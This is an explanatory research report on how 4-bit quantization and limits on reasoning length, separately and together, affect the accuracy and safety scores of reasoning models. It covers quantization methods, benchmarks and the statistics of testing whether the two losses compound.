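# How low numerical precision and limits on reasoning length together affect the skill and safety of reasoning models

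## Numerical precision, reasoning length and how each is reduced

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. The extra text improves its results on hard problems but makes every reply slower and more expensive. Two common ways to reduce the time and expense are to store the model's numbers in fewer bits, which is called quantization, and to limit how long the model reasons before it must answer. Either method may make the model less skilled or less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Few researchers have measured whether using both does more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

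Suppose a developer tests an open model at 16 bits per number, with room for 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, and publishes its scores for mathematics and refusals. A user then downloads a 4-bit copy because the original does not fit on a laptop, and sets a limit of 512 reasoning tokens because the laptop is slow. The published scores are for a different configuration from the user's. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this combination in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*. They gave 4-bit models a target of 512 reasoning tokens and prompts written to extract harmful replies.

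### Why a long trace is expensive

A language model writes one token at a time. It passes the latest token through its layers to get a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and appends it to the text. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace (the text before the final answer, also called the chain of thought) and then the answer. A trace of 10,000 tokens takes about 10,000 passes through the model, which must run one after another because each token depends on those before it. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, timed the Qwen3 family of open models on a single data-centre GPU and found that total time depended mainly on output length at every model size and precision they tried.

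Long traces also take up memory. Each layer of the model has an attention mechanism, through which a new token draws on earlier ones. For every token, the layer computes a key, which governs how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which carries the content they take from it. Recomputing all the keys and values at every step would waste a great deal of work, so the model keeps them in what engineers call the KV cache. Kim and colleagues give its size in bytes as

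tokens × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number

where the heads are parallel parts of the attention mechanism and the 2 covers one key and one value. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 16 bits this comes to 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KB, for every token. The weights take the same space however long the model reasons. The cache keeps growing, and in a 4-bit copy of this model it matches the weights in size at about 18,000 tokens.

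### Rounding a weight to four bits

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training. Full precision, in the studies of reasoning models discussed here, means 16 bits per weight, usually in a format called BF16. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns and four bits allow sixteen, so a 4-bit copy has to represent every weight by one of sixteen levels. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, set out the usual rule:

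q = clip(round(x / s) + z)

Here x is the original weight and q is the integer that replaces it. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring levels. The zero-point z is an integer that shifts the grid so that zero is represented exactly. Clipping keeps the result within the available range, which is 0 to 2^b − 1 for b bits, or 0 to 15 for four bits. To use the weight again, the computer reverses the shift and scaling by calculating s × (q − z).

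For example, the four weights −0.62, −0.11, 0.33 and 0.88 span 1.50. Sixteen levels have fifteen gaps, so the step size is s = 1.50 / 15 = 0.10. The lowest weight is about six steps below zero, so the zero point is z = 6.

| Weight x | x / s | Rounded | Stored q | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | −6.2 | −6 | 0 | −0.60 | +0.02 |
| −0.11 | −1.1 | −1 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
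| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 9 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.88 | 8.8 | 9 | 15 | 0.90 | +0.02 |

No error exceeds 0.05, which is half a step. Removing a bit roughly doubles the step. For the same weights, the step would be 0.006 at eight bits and 0.21 at three bits.

Clipping changed nothing in this example, but it would change a weight of 1.20 on the same grid. Its code of 18 would be clipped to 15, and the restored weight would be 0.90. A larger scale avoids the clipping error but makes the rounding error worse for every other weight, which is why outliers are a problem. If the last weight were 5.00 instead of 0.88, and the grid were stretched to fit it, the step would grow to 0.37 and the weight of −0.11 would be rounded to zero.

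A common remedy is to give each group of 128 consecutive weights its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight. Kim and colleagues also left some parts of their models, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers, at 16 bits. A "4-bit model" therefore averages somewhat more than four bits per weight.

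The label is also ambiguous because weights are only some of the numbers involved. Activations are the intermediate results a model computes for each token, and the KV cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 for eight bits in both. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) add a third number for the cache, so 4-16-16 means that only the weights have low precision, and 16-16-3 means that only the cache does. A finding about W4A16 does not carry over to a model with 4-bit activations. Balaji and colleagues lowered the precision of only the weights, so their results apply only to that case. Other forms of compression, such as pruning, which removes weights, and distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, are not covered here.

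### Methods of quantization

The worked example uses round-to-nearest, the simplest form of post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model's weights with little or no further training. Round-to-nearest rounds each weight independently and needs no sample text. Researchers use it mostly as a baseline.

In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) judge the rounding by its effect on a layer's output. They run a small sample of text through the model, record the inputs X that reach a layer with weights W, and look for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize the squared difference between WX and ŴX. The algorithm rounds the weights column by column, and after each step it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to offset the error so far. For example, if two inputs tend to rise and fall together, it can compensate for rounding up the first input's weight by lowering the second's. Quantizing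 a model with 175 billion parameters took about four GPU hours.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) is based on the finding that a few weights matter far more than the rest. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to three bits. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.86 to 23.54. When they kept the 1% of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits, perplexity fell to 11.39. (A channel is the set of weights that multiply one input.) Keeping the 1% with the largest weights at 16 bits barely helped.

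Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets most of the benefit by multiplying the important weights by a factor greater than one before rounding and dividing the matching inputs by the same factor. The product stays the same, but the rounding error on those weights shrinks because the largest weight in the group, which sets the step size, seldom changes. A factor of two brought perplexity to 11.92. Larger factors began to degrade the other channels, so the method searches for a compromise in each layer.

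AWQ and GPTQ both depend on sample text, but GPTQ appears to be more sensitive to the choice. Lin and colleagues prepared quantized copies of OPT-6.7B with either medical abstracts or company emails, then tested each copy on the other kind of text. The mismatch raised perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 under AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 under GPTQ. Lin and colleagues developed AWQ, and OPT-6.7B does no long reasoning, but the result is a reason to check whether the text used to prepare a quantized copy resembled the task.

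People who run models on their own machines often use quantized models stored as GGUF files, the format of the program llama.cpp. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a documentation page from the developer of the Qwen models, explains that the program stores weights in low precision, converts them back for computation, and can mix several precisions within one model. Users choose a preset such as Q4_K_M or Q8_0. If the errors are too large, Qwen suggests using sample text to identify which weights to quantize more carefully. The digit in a preset's name is only the approximate number of bits per weight. llama.cpp's *quantize*, the guide to the conversion tool, lists Q4_K_M at 4.84 bits per weight for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

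Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training. The model computes with the rounded weights while training adjusts the underlying ones, so that they settle at values that still work well after rounding. Since rounding has no useful gradient, the training algorithm has to approximate one. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* that most developers round finished models instead because training at this scale is expensive, even though it can adapt the weights better.

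### Why fewer bits make each token faster

The gain from using 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations comes from moving less data. The arithmetic takes no less compute, and the processor does a little extra work to convert each weight back to 16 bits before multiplying.

Lin and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 16-bit weights on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The model took 10 milliseconds to read a 200-token prompt and 310 milliseconds to write 20 tokens. It can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it fetches the weights from memory once for the whole prompt. When it writes, it must fetch every weight again for each token. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 GB, and the card reads about 1,000 GB per second, so each fetch takes about 14 milliseconds. That would explain nearly all of the measured 15.5 milliseconds per token. The card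 can do 165 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but writing text requires only about one operation per byte. Four-bit weights reduce the data fetched to a quarter, so they can make writing at most about four times as fast.

Actual speed-ups vary considerably. Frantar and colleagues reported speed-ups of 3.25 times on a high-end GPU and 4.5 times on a cheaper one, for very large models. Lian and colleagues got only 1.2 to 1.4 times from a widely used 4-bit implementation when serving 1 to 16 requests at once. Model size probably explains part of the difference, since Kim and colleagues also saw modest gains up to 8 billion parameters and clearer ones at 14 and 32 billion. On a busy server, many requests share each read of the weights, but every request needs its own KV cache, so the caches come to take up most of the memory.

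All these figures are per token, but the user waits for the whole reply. In the timings by Kim and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model took 137.7 seconds to write 6,000 tokens at 16 bits, while its 4-bit copy wrote 10,000 tokens in 130.1 seconds. A user could use the extra speed for longer reasoning. But if the 4-bit copy needed 11,000 tokens to reach the same answer as the 16-bit model did in 6,000, it would be slower overall.

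### Ways of limiting reasoning

The crudest limit is a hard cut-off, which stops generation after a maximum number of tokens. Liu and colleagues, for example, allowed 32,768 tokens per problem. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the cut-off, it gives no answer, and a benchmark counts the problem as wrong. A low score under a tight cut-off may therefore mean that the model reasoned badly, or only that it reached the limit before it finished.

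Budget forcing controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with their model s1, and Kim and colleagues used it to set budgets from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens. When the trace reaches the budget, the software inserts a prompt for the final answer, and the model must answer from the reasoning it has so far. If the model tries to stop early, the software replaces its stop signal with the word "Wait" and the reasoning continues. Doing both fixes the length exactly, which allows clean comparisons, but a model that would have finished an easy problem in 1,000 tokens has to keep reasoning. Some experimenters only cut traces short.

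A developer can also train a model to keep to a requested length. Length-controlled policy optimization, which Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck introduced in 2025 with their L1 models, adds an instruction such as "Think for n tokens" to each prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and penalises the model for missing the requested length. Balaji and colleagues trained an L1 model further on safety data, rewarding safe replies instead of correct ones and setting n at random, up to 4,000, for each prompt. A model trained this way can plan a short argument, whereas budget forcing cuts off a long one in the middle. The two may well fail differently at 512 tokens, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other. The training also changes the weights, so comparing an L1 model with an ordinary one mixes the effect of length with the effect of training.

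Commercial models usually offer a coarser control. OpenAI's API, for example, has a reasoning-effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. The same level can produce a short trace for one question and a long one for another, since it does not specify a number of tokens. Precision is harder for customers to find out. The name of a GGUF file normally includes it, but customers of a hosted model have no file to inspect and depend on what the provider publishes.

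### The recurring benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a small set of tests:

- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. One year's set has 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 percentage points; Liu and colleagues pooled four years to reduce the noise.
- MATH-500 has 500 competition problems that range from easy to hard.
- GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems in arithmetic and simple algebra.
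- GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics at doctoral level.
- LiveCodeBench sets programming problems and runs the model's code against tests.
- StrongREJECT measures how a model responds to harmful requests; Balaji and colleagues used 60 prompts written to get past a model's refusals.
- XSTest includes harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and shows how often a model refuses without need.

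## How losses are scored and when two losses compound

Each of these benchmarks scores a set of replies as a percentage. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a person or another model has to decide whether a reply was safe, so safety scores are harder to compare between studies.

### What the scores count

The usual measure of skill is pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly at the first attempt. Balaji and colleagues write it as

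pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

where K is the number of questions and each p is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If experimenters draw several answers to each question, p becomes the fraction that were correct. For mathematics a program compares the final answer with a key.

The safety version, safe@1, uses the same formula but counts safe replies. Balaji and colleagues labelled the replies with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They also used Llama Guard to set the reward when training their models on safety data, so the scores may partly reflect training to match this one classifier's labels.

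Other studies report the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests a model declines) or the attack success rate (the share that draw a harmful reply). *Q-resafe* (2025), a study of safety in quantized models, uses the attack success rate. A higher attack success rate is worse, so comparing it with safe@1 requires subtracting it from 100 first.

These measures can give different results. If a model answers a request for a bomb recipe with garbled text, the reply is safe and the attack has failed, but the model has not refused. Heavy quantization and an abrupt cut-off can both produce such replies, so safe@1 may rise only because the model has stopped making sense. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) raises the same doubt about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The models it tested complied with the fewest harmful requests at a temperature of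 1.0, possibly because their replies were less coherent.

The labels are uncertain. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, a project report on the safety cost of faster inference, found that automated safety classifiers and general-purpose judge models agreed little more than by chance (a kappa of 0.147, where 1 is perfect agreement). Short length limits may increase such disagreement. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a judge model and a human disagreed on 27.9% of replies that hit a length limit, compared with 12.9% of those that ended before it.

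### The interaction between two savings

Whether two savings compound depends on four scores. Let F be the full-precision model and Q its quantized copy, and test each with long and short reasoning. The losses, all measured from the full-precision model with long reasoning, are:

- loss from quantization alone = F_long − Q_long
- loss from the cap alone = F_long − F_short
- joint loss = F_long − Q_short

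The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses. Writing out the terms and cancelling gives

interaction = (F_short − Q_short) − (F_long − Q_long)

which is the precision gap at short length minus the precision gap at long length. If it is positive, the losses compound. If it is zero they are additive, and if it is negative they are sub-additive. Regrouping the same four terms shows that it also equals the cost of the cap to the quantized model minus its cost to the original. Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction*, use the name "interaction contrast" for this kind of departure from additivity.

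Testing whether two losses compound requires all four scores. Balaji and colleagues report that safe@1 fell from 40% to 10% when they quantized a model to four bits at 512 reasoning tokens. This 30-point drop is evidence of compounding only if the drop at longer lengths was smaller. Some analysts skip the fourth score and add the separate losses. *Conclusive Report 134-137* does this for quantization and concurrency (serving several requests at once), and acknowledges that no experiment had tested whether the two effects were independent.

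### Points, ratios and odds

Suppose the four scores are as follows.

| | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Quantized | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Loss from quantization | 10 | 10 | |

In percentage points, the losses are exactly additive, because 10 plus 30 equals the 40-point drop in the score from 80 to 40. Losses can also be combined in ways other than subtraction.

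Quantization alone left the model with 70/80 of its original score, and the cap alone left it with 50/80. If each removes a fixed proportion of the remaining score, the expected score with both is 80 × 0.875 × 0.625 = 43.75. The observed score of 40 is lower, so the losses compound slightly on this scale.

A third method uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, 70% to 2.33, and 50% to 1. Quantization alone multiplied the odds by 0.583, and the cap alone multiplied them by 0.25. Multiplying the original odds of 4 by both factors would give odds of 0.583, or a score of about 36.8%. The observed score of 40% is higher, so the losses are sub-additive in log-odds (taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition).

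Counting failures instead of successes gives yet another answer. Failures rose from 20% to 30% with quantization alone and to 50% with the cap alone, so multiplying the two ratios predicts 20 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 75% failures when both are applied. The actual rate was 60%. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when risks combine additively, the combined risk is always lower than multiplying their ratios predicts.

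| Scale | Predicted score with both savings | What the observed 40 means |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | Exactly additive |
| Ratio of successes | 43.75 | Slight compounding |
| Log-odds | 36.8 | Sub-additive |
| Ratio of failures | 25 | Strongly sub-additive |

Epidemiologists have long had this problem, because whether two exposures appear to interact depends on whether their risks are expected to add or multiply. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) reviews data on asbestos, smoking and lung cancer in which one exposure alone multiplied the risk by 21.7 and the other by 10.2. Together they multiplied it by 43.1, which is far below the 221.3 expected from multiplying the risks and slightly, but not statistically significantly, above the 30.9 expected from adding them. The same data could therefore support a claim of independent effects if the risks are expected to add, or of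 negative interaction if they are expected to multiply.

Points are the most useful scale for someone deciding how to run a model, because they give the number of extra failures per hundred requests. Here, "compounding" means compounding in points unless stated otherwise. Published tests may implicitly use another scale. For example, logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, works in log-odds, so its interaction term can be zero even when the losses compound in points.

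The claim that two losses compound is safer if it holds on several scales. In the example, a joint score of 30 would be below the predictions from all three scales (points, successes and log-odds), while a score of 38 would be below only two. If quantization lowered the score with long reasoning and raised it with short reasoning, no change of scale could remove the interaction. According to the 2007 review, some statisticians would call only such reversals essential, but that standard would rule out nearly everything else as evidence.

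### Floors and ceilings

A score cannot fall below zero, so if a cap reduces the full-precision model's score from 80 to 5, quantization can remove at most 5 more points. If quantization removes 10 points at long length, the interaction is at most 5 − 10 = −5, even if the capped quantized model solves nothing. Such a sub-additive result shows only that the cap had already removed almost all of the score. This can easily happen on difficult tests such as AIME when small models have few tokens. On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score from guessing, about 25% with four options.

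Ceilings can make losses seem to compound. A hypothetical model might give safe replies to 99% of harmful requests with long reasoning, while its quantized copy manages 98%. With short reasoning, the scores are 80% and 70%. The precision gap grows from 1 point to 10, which is an interaction when measured in points. In log-odds, however, the separate losses predict a joint score of about 66%, so the combined loss at the observed 70% is sub-additive. One interpretation is that quantization weakened the model all along, but high scores with long reasoning hid the damage. The extra failures with short reasoning are real either way, but under this interpretation they don't show that short reasoning makes quantization more harmful to the model's underlying ability. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing prompts on which all four scores fall in the middle of the range.

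### Equal tokens, equal seconds and equal memory

The interaction defined above compares models at equal token limits, which is the right way to test whether a cap harms a quantized model more than an unquantized one. A user with a fixed amount of time needs to know which configuration gives the best answer in, say, 30 seconds, and that comparison can give a different result.

On AIME problems, Balaji and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 42.11 tokens per second at full precision and 69.19 in its 8-bit copy. With 2,048 tokens each, the original scored 12.66% and the copy 10.92%. At the measured speeds, the original needed about 49 seconds to write that many tokens and the copy about 30. (The paper's text gives 22.06 seconds for the copy, which does not match its own speed measurements.) With 1,024 tokens, or about 24 seconds, the original scored within roughly a point of the copy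 at 2,048, so the two were nearly level for similar amounts of time. The gap at equal tokens is only about half an AIME problem, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence about quantization.

Models can also be compared at equal memory use. The 16-bit weights of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model take up about 8 GB, and its 4-bit weights about 2.7 GB. At 144 KB of KV cache per token, the memory saved could hold roughly 36,000 more tokens of reasoning. It could also be used to run a larger quantized model. Neither comparison measures how the 16-bit and 4-bit models differ when both stop at 512 tokens.

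The losses from lower precision and shorter reasoning can thus compound at equal tokens, even when using both is the best choice for a fixed time or amount of memory. A quantized model that matches the full-precision model at equal seconds may still be harmed by quantization, since it may have needed a longer trace to get there. Giving both models the same token limit does not guarantee that they use the same number of tokens. Under a generous limit, each model stops when it finishes, and one may write much more than the other.

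### Chance differences between scores

In each configuration, Balaji and colleagues took only one reply to each of their 60 StrongREJECT prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, as

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

for a score p on n prompts. At 40% and 60 prompts this is 6.3 points. The interaction combines four scores, and if their errors are independent the variances add:

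√(4 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.126, or 12.6 points

A 95% confidence interval would extend about 25 points on either side of the estimate. If the true interaction were zero, chance alone would produce an apparent interaction of at least 15 points, positive or negative, nearly a quarter of the time. An experimenter would need about 750 prompts per configuration for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction, based on Miller's sample-size formula extended to four scores.

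Using the same prompts in every configuration can reduce the standard error if the experimenter calculates the interaction separately for each prompt and computes the standard error from those 60 values. A prompt that every configuration fails then contributes zero instead of adding noise. If the scores on each prompt have a correlation of 0.5 between any two configurations, the standard error falls from 12.6 points to 8.9. That correlation is realistic, since Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of a paired difference was about equal to the variance of one model's scores, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation between a model and its own quantized copy may well be higher.

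A score varies because some sets of prompts are harder than others and because the model can reply differently to the same prompt. Averaging K replies per prompt divides the variance from the replies by K but doesn't change the variance from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and the reduction can't exceed two thirds however many answers are sampled.

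Pairing and averaging work well together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable with unpaired single answers. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures apply to a single gap between two models. An interaction is a difference between two gaps, so estimating it with the same precision takes more data.

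However, ten replies to each of 60 prompts are not 600 independent observations. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 2.0 points for a single score of 40%, but the correct figure is between 2.0 and 6.3 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, therefore groups repeated answers by question. Understated standard errors appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

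At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token. Balaji and colleagues used this method, called greedy decoding, but Miller advises against using it to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure, which triples the variance between questions. Repeating the test cannot average out the added variance, because the model gives the same reply each time.

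Greedy decoding also makes the reply to a single prompt very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with 8-bit copies that predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals. After Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, only 7 to 35% of the copies' replies matched the originals token for token, and the safety label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts. The overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. If a quantized model newly complies with a handful of prompts, that is therefore weak evidence that quantization made it less safe. Kaya used the 8-bit copy as a control, comparing the shift in its overall rate with the shift in the 4-bit copy's.

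### A test of precision and temperature

Engineers often change precision and sampling temperature together. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) ran a factorial experiment, which tested the two settings in combination instead of varying one at a time. They ran nine instruction-tuned models from six families at three precisions (16 bits, 8 bits with GPTQ and 4 bits with AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Six judge models labelled the replies, about 322,000 in total from 161 configurations.

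That is about 2,000 replies per configuration. If the replies were independent, the standard error of an unpaired interaction between scores near 40% would be about 2.2 points, compared with 12.6 for 60 prompts. Having several replies to the same prompt would make this error larger.

Four-bit quantization left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. It did the clearest damage to SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures made vulnerable models' decisions much less stable, even when the average attack success rate changed little.

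Prasad and Pal used the Compound Degradation Index to test whether quantization and temperature made each other's effects worse. The index compares their combined damage with the damage expected from their separate effects. It is positive when the combined damage is larger than expected and negative when it is smaller. The index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, and Prasad and Pal concluded that the two settings do not systematically compound.

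This is good evidence that two departures from the tested configuration don't necessarily compound. The evidence is limited, though, because 4-bit precision did not harm most of the models, so there was often little damage from quantization for temperature to amplify.

The result is weak evidence about limits on reasoning length. Raising the temperature changes how the model chooses each token but does not force it to answer early. A cap on reasoning length does force an early answer, possibly before the model has considered whether a request is harmful. If quantization makes a model need more tokens to reach the same point, a fixed cap will cut off more of the quantized model's reasoning than of the original's. The losses from low precision and a cap could therefore compound, even though those from low precision and temperature mostly did not.

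## What low precision does to accuracy and to the length of reasoning

Researchers differ on whether quantization makes reasoning longer, but they largely agree on how it affects accuracy. In April 2025, Liu and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of quantized reasoning models. Six of their seven models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had distilled from its large reasoning model, R1. The seventh, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The limit of 32,768 tokens per problem was generous, so the results approximate the accuracy lost to quantization alone.

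### Accuracy at eight, four and three bits

The table gives average scores (%) on AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench when only the weights have low precision.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, AWQ | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, AWQ | 3 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 48.7 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 32.1 | 38.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 63.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 71.9 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
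| Distilled Qwen 32B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 69.7 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 59.7 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 46.3 | 32.7 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 74.1 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 | 72.8 | 75.8 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that 4-bit weights are nearly lossless, lowering scores by a point or less, and that 3-bit weights are risky. Their 4-bit results were a little worse than that. With the better method for each model, three models stayed within a point of the original, but the other four lost 1.4 to 2.6 points. At 3 bits, again with the better method, losses ranged from 2.2 points for QwQ-32B to 13.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

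Using eight bits for the weights, activations and KV cache together lowered accuracy by less than a point with the best method. Using four bits for all three lowered it much more, by about 10 points for each of the two smallest Qwen models and by 2.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

Small differences in these scores mean little. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.3% with 4-bit GPTQ weights and 57.5% with 3-bit ones. Lowering the precision is very unlikely to have improved the model. The gap of 4.2 points is only five of the 120 problems, and the standard error of a single score in this range is about 4.5 points.

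### Model size, difficulty and training

Among the distilled Qwen models, the larger ones tolerated low precision better. With the better method, the smallest model lost 10.7 points at three bits and the two largest lost about 3. Size is a poor guide across model families, though, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more at three bits (7.2 points) than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen (4.5). Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, also found that how well models tolerated 8-bit and 4-bit precision depended on their size. They tested the Qwen2.5 models, which are not reasoning models, on 14 basic tasks such as sorting and adding lists of numbers.

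Low precision reduces accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy loss on AIME is up to four times the loss on GSM8K, though some of their results show a wider gap. With 3-bit AWQ weights, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 15 points on AIME, 4.8 on MATH-500 and 2.4 on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues suspect that rounding errors accumulate over the longer traces that hard problems need.

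Part of this pattern comes from measuring losses in percentage points. The model started at 45% on AIME but at 94.6% on MATH-500, close to the maximum. Quantization multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about the same factor on both tests, 0.52 on AIME and 0.50 on MATH-500. The odds fell less on GSM8K, where the factor was 0.76. A low starting score can also hide damage on the hardest test, because the score has little room to fall. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model went to 3-bit AWQ weights, it lost 35.6 points on MATH-500 but only 18.3 on AIME, where it had started at 21.7%.

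Liu and colleagues also concluded that reinforcement-trained models lose more accuracy at low precision than distilled ones, but their evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models with inconsistent results. They suggest that distilled models learn more general and stable patterns from their teacher. With 3-bit AWQ weights, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME and the distilled Qwen model of the same size lost 10. With 3-bit GPTQ weights, QwQ-32B lost 0.8 points and the distilled model lost 4.2. QwQ-32B also lost less on average when weights, activations and cache were all reduced to four bits.

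### The choice of method

Neither of the two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, is clearly better. GPTQ beat AWQ on four of the seven models at four bits and on a different set of four at three bits. Liu and colleagues recommend AWQ because it is quicker to apply and less sensitive to the sample text.

A quantization method that doesn't suit a model can ruin its accuracy at a precision that is otherwise safe. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 63.3% at full precision. With a 4-bit KV cache and everything else at 16 bits, it scored 61.6% under one method and 6.3% under another. The second method failed because the model adds a few very large constants, called biases, when it computes its keys. These biases stretch the rounding grid, as the outlier weight did in the earlier example. The successful method rounded the keys before adding the biases.

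Results from ordinary language models also vary widely. *Does quantization affect models’ performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports an average drop of about 0.8% at eight bits, but drops of up to 59% at four bits on tasks with long inputs. On the same task and with the same 4-bit method, Qwen-2.5 72B lost little while Llama-3.1 70B lost 32%, so near-lossless scores for one 4-bit model are weak evidence about another. Reading a long document is different from writing a long reasoning trace, but both require the model to use tokens from far back.

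### Two accounts of reasoning length

Liu and colleagues found that the output lengths of quantized models closely matched those of the originals with 4-bit weights, with a 4-bit cache, and with eight bits throughout. With 3-bit weights, or with four bits throughout, the models tended to write more, especially the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Yet in their abstract they wrote that quantized models "do not exhibit increased output lengths", contrary to expectations, and they kept the sentence when they revised the paper in August 2025 for the COLM conference. Someone who cites only the abstract could use the paper as evidence against token inflation (the extra reasoning a quantized model writes compared with its original), although the 3-bit results support it.

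In May 2026, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues also reported, in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, that aggressive post-training quantization lowers accuracy and lengthens reasoning in mathematics, coding and science. Lian and colleagues published the most detailed measurements a few days later. They tested three models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14 billion parameters), and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

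They rounded only the weights, to four and three bits, using up to five methods: round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, HQQ (which needs no sample text) and ParoQuant (which rotates pairs of channels to even out large values before rounding). Six of the benchmarks test reasoning: AIME, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, BBH (a mixed set of 23 kinds of multi-step problem) and MBPP (basic Python exercises). They used 100 questions from each benchmark, except AIME, which has 30, and ran the models at temperature zero.

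To compare lengths, Lian and colleagues define the CoT Token Inflation Ratio (CoT stands for chain of thought). For one benchmark it is

inflation ratio = (L_quantized − L_original) / L_original × 100%

where L is the average number of reasoning tokens per question. A ratio of zero means no change, and 100% means that the traces doubled in length. The overall ratio is the plain average of the six benchmarks' ratios. The table shows it beside average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

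| Copy | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B inflation | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Qwen3-30B inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72.5% | – | 74.8% | – |
| 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 61.2% | +42.5% | 75.6% | +43.0% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 73.2% | +8.2% | 74.1% | +14.4% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 71.6% | +12.0% | 74.6% | +3.7% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 70.7% | +6.0% | 77.3% | +3.9% |
| 4 bits, ParoQuant | 72.8% | +4.7% | – | – |
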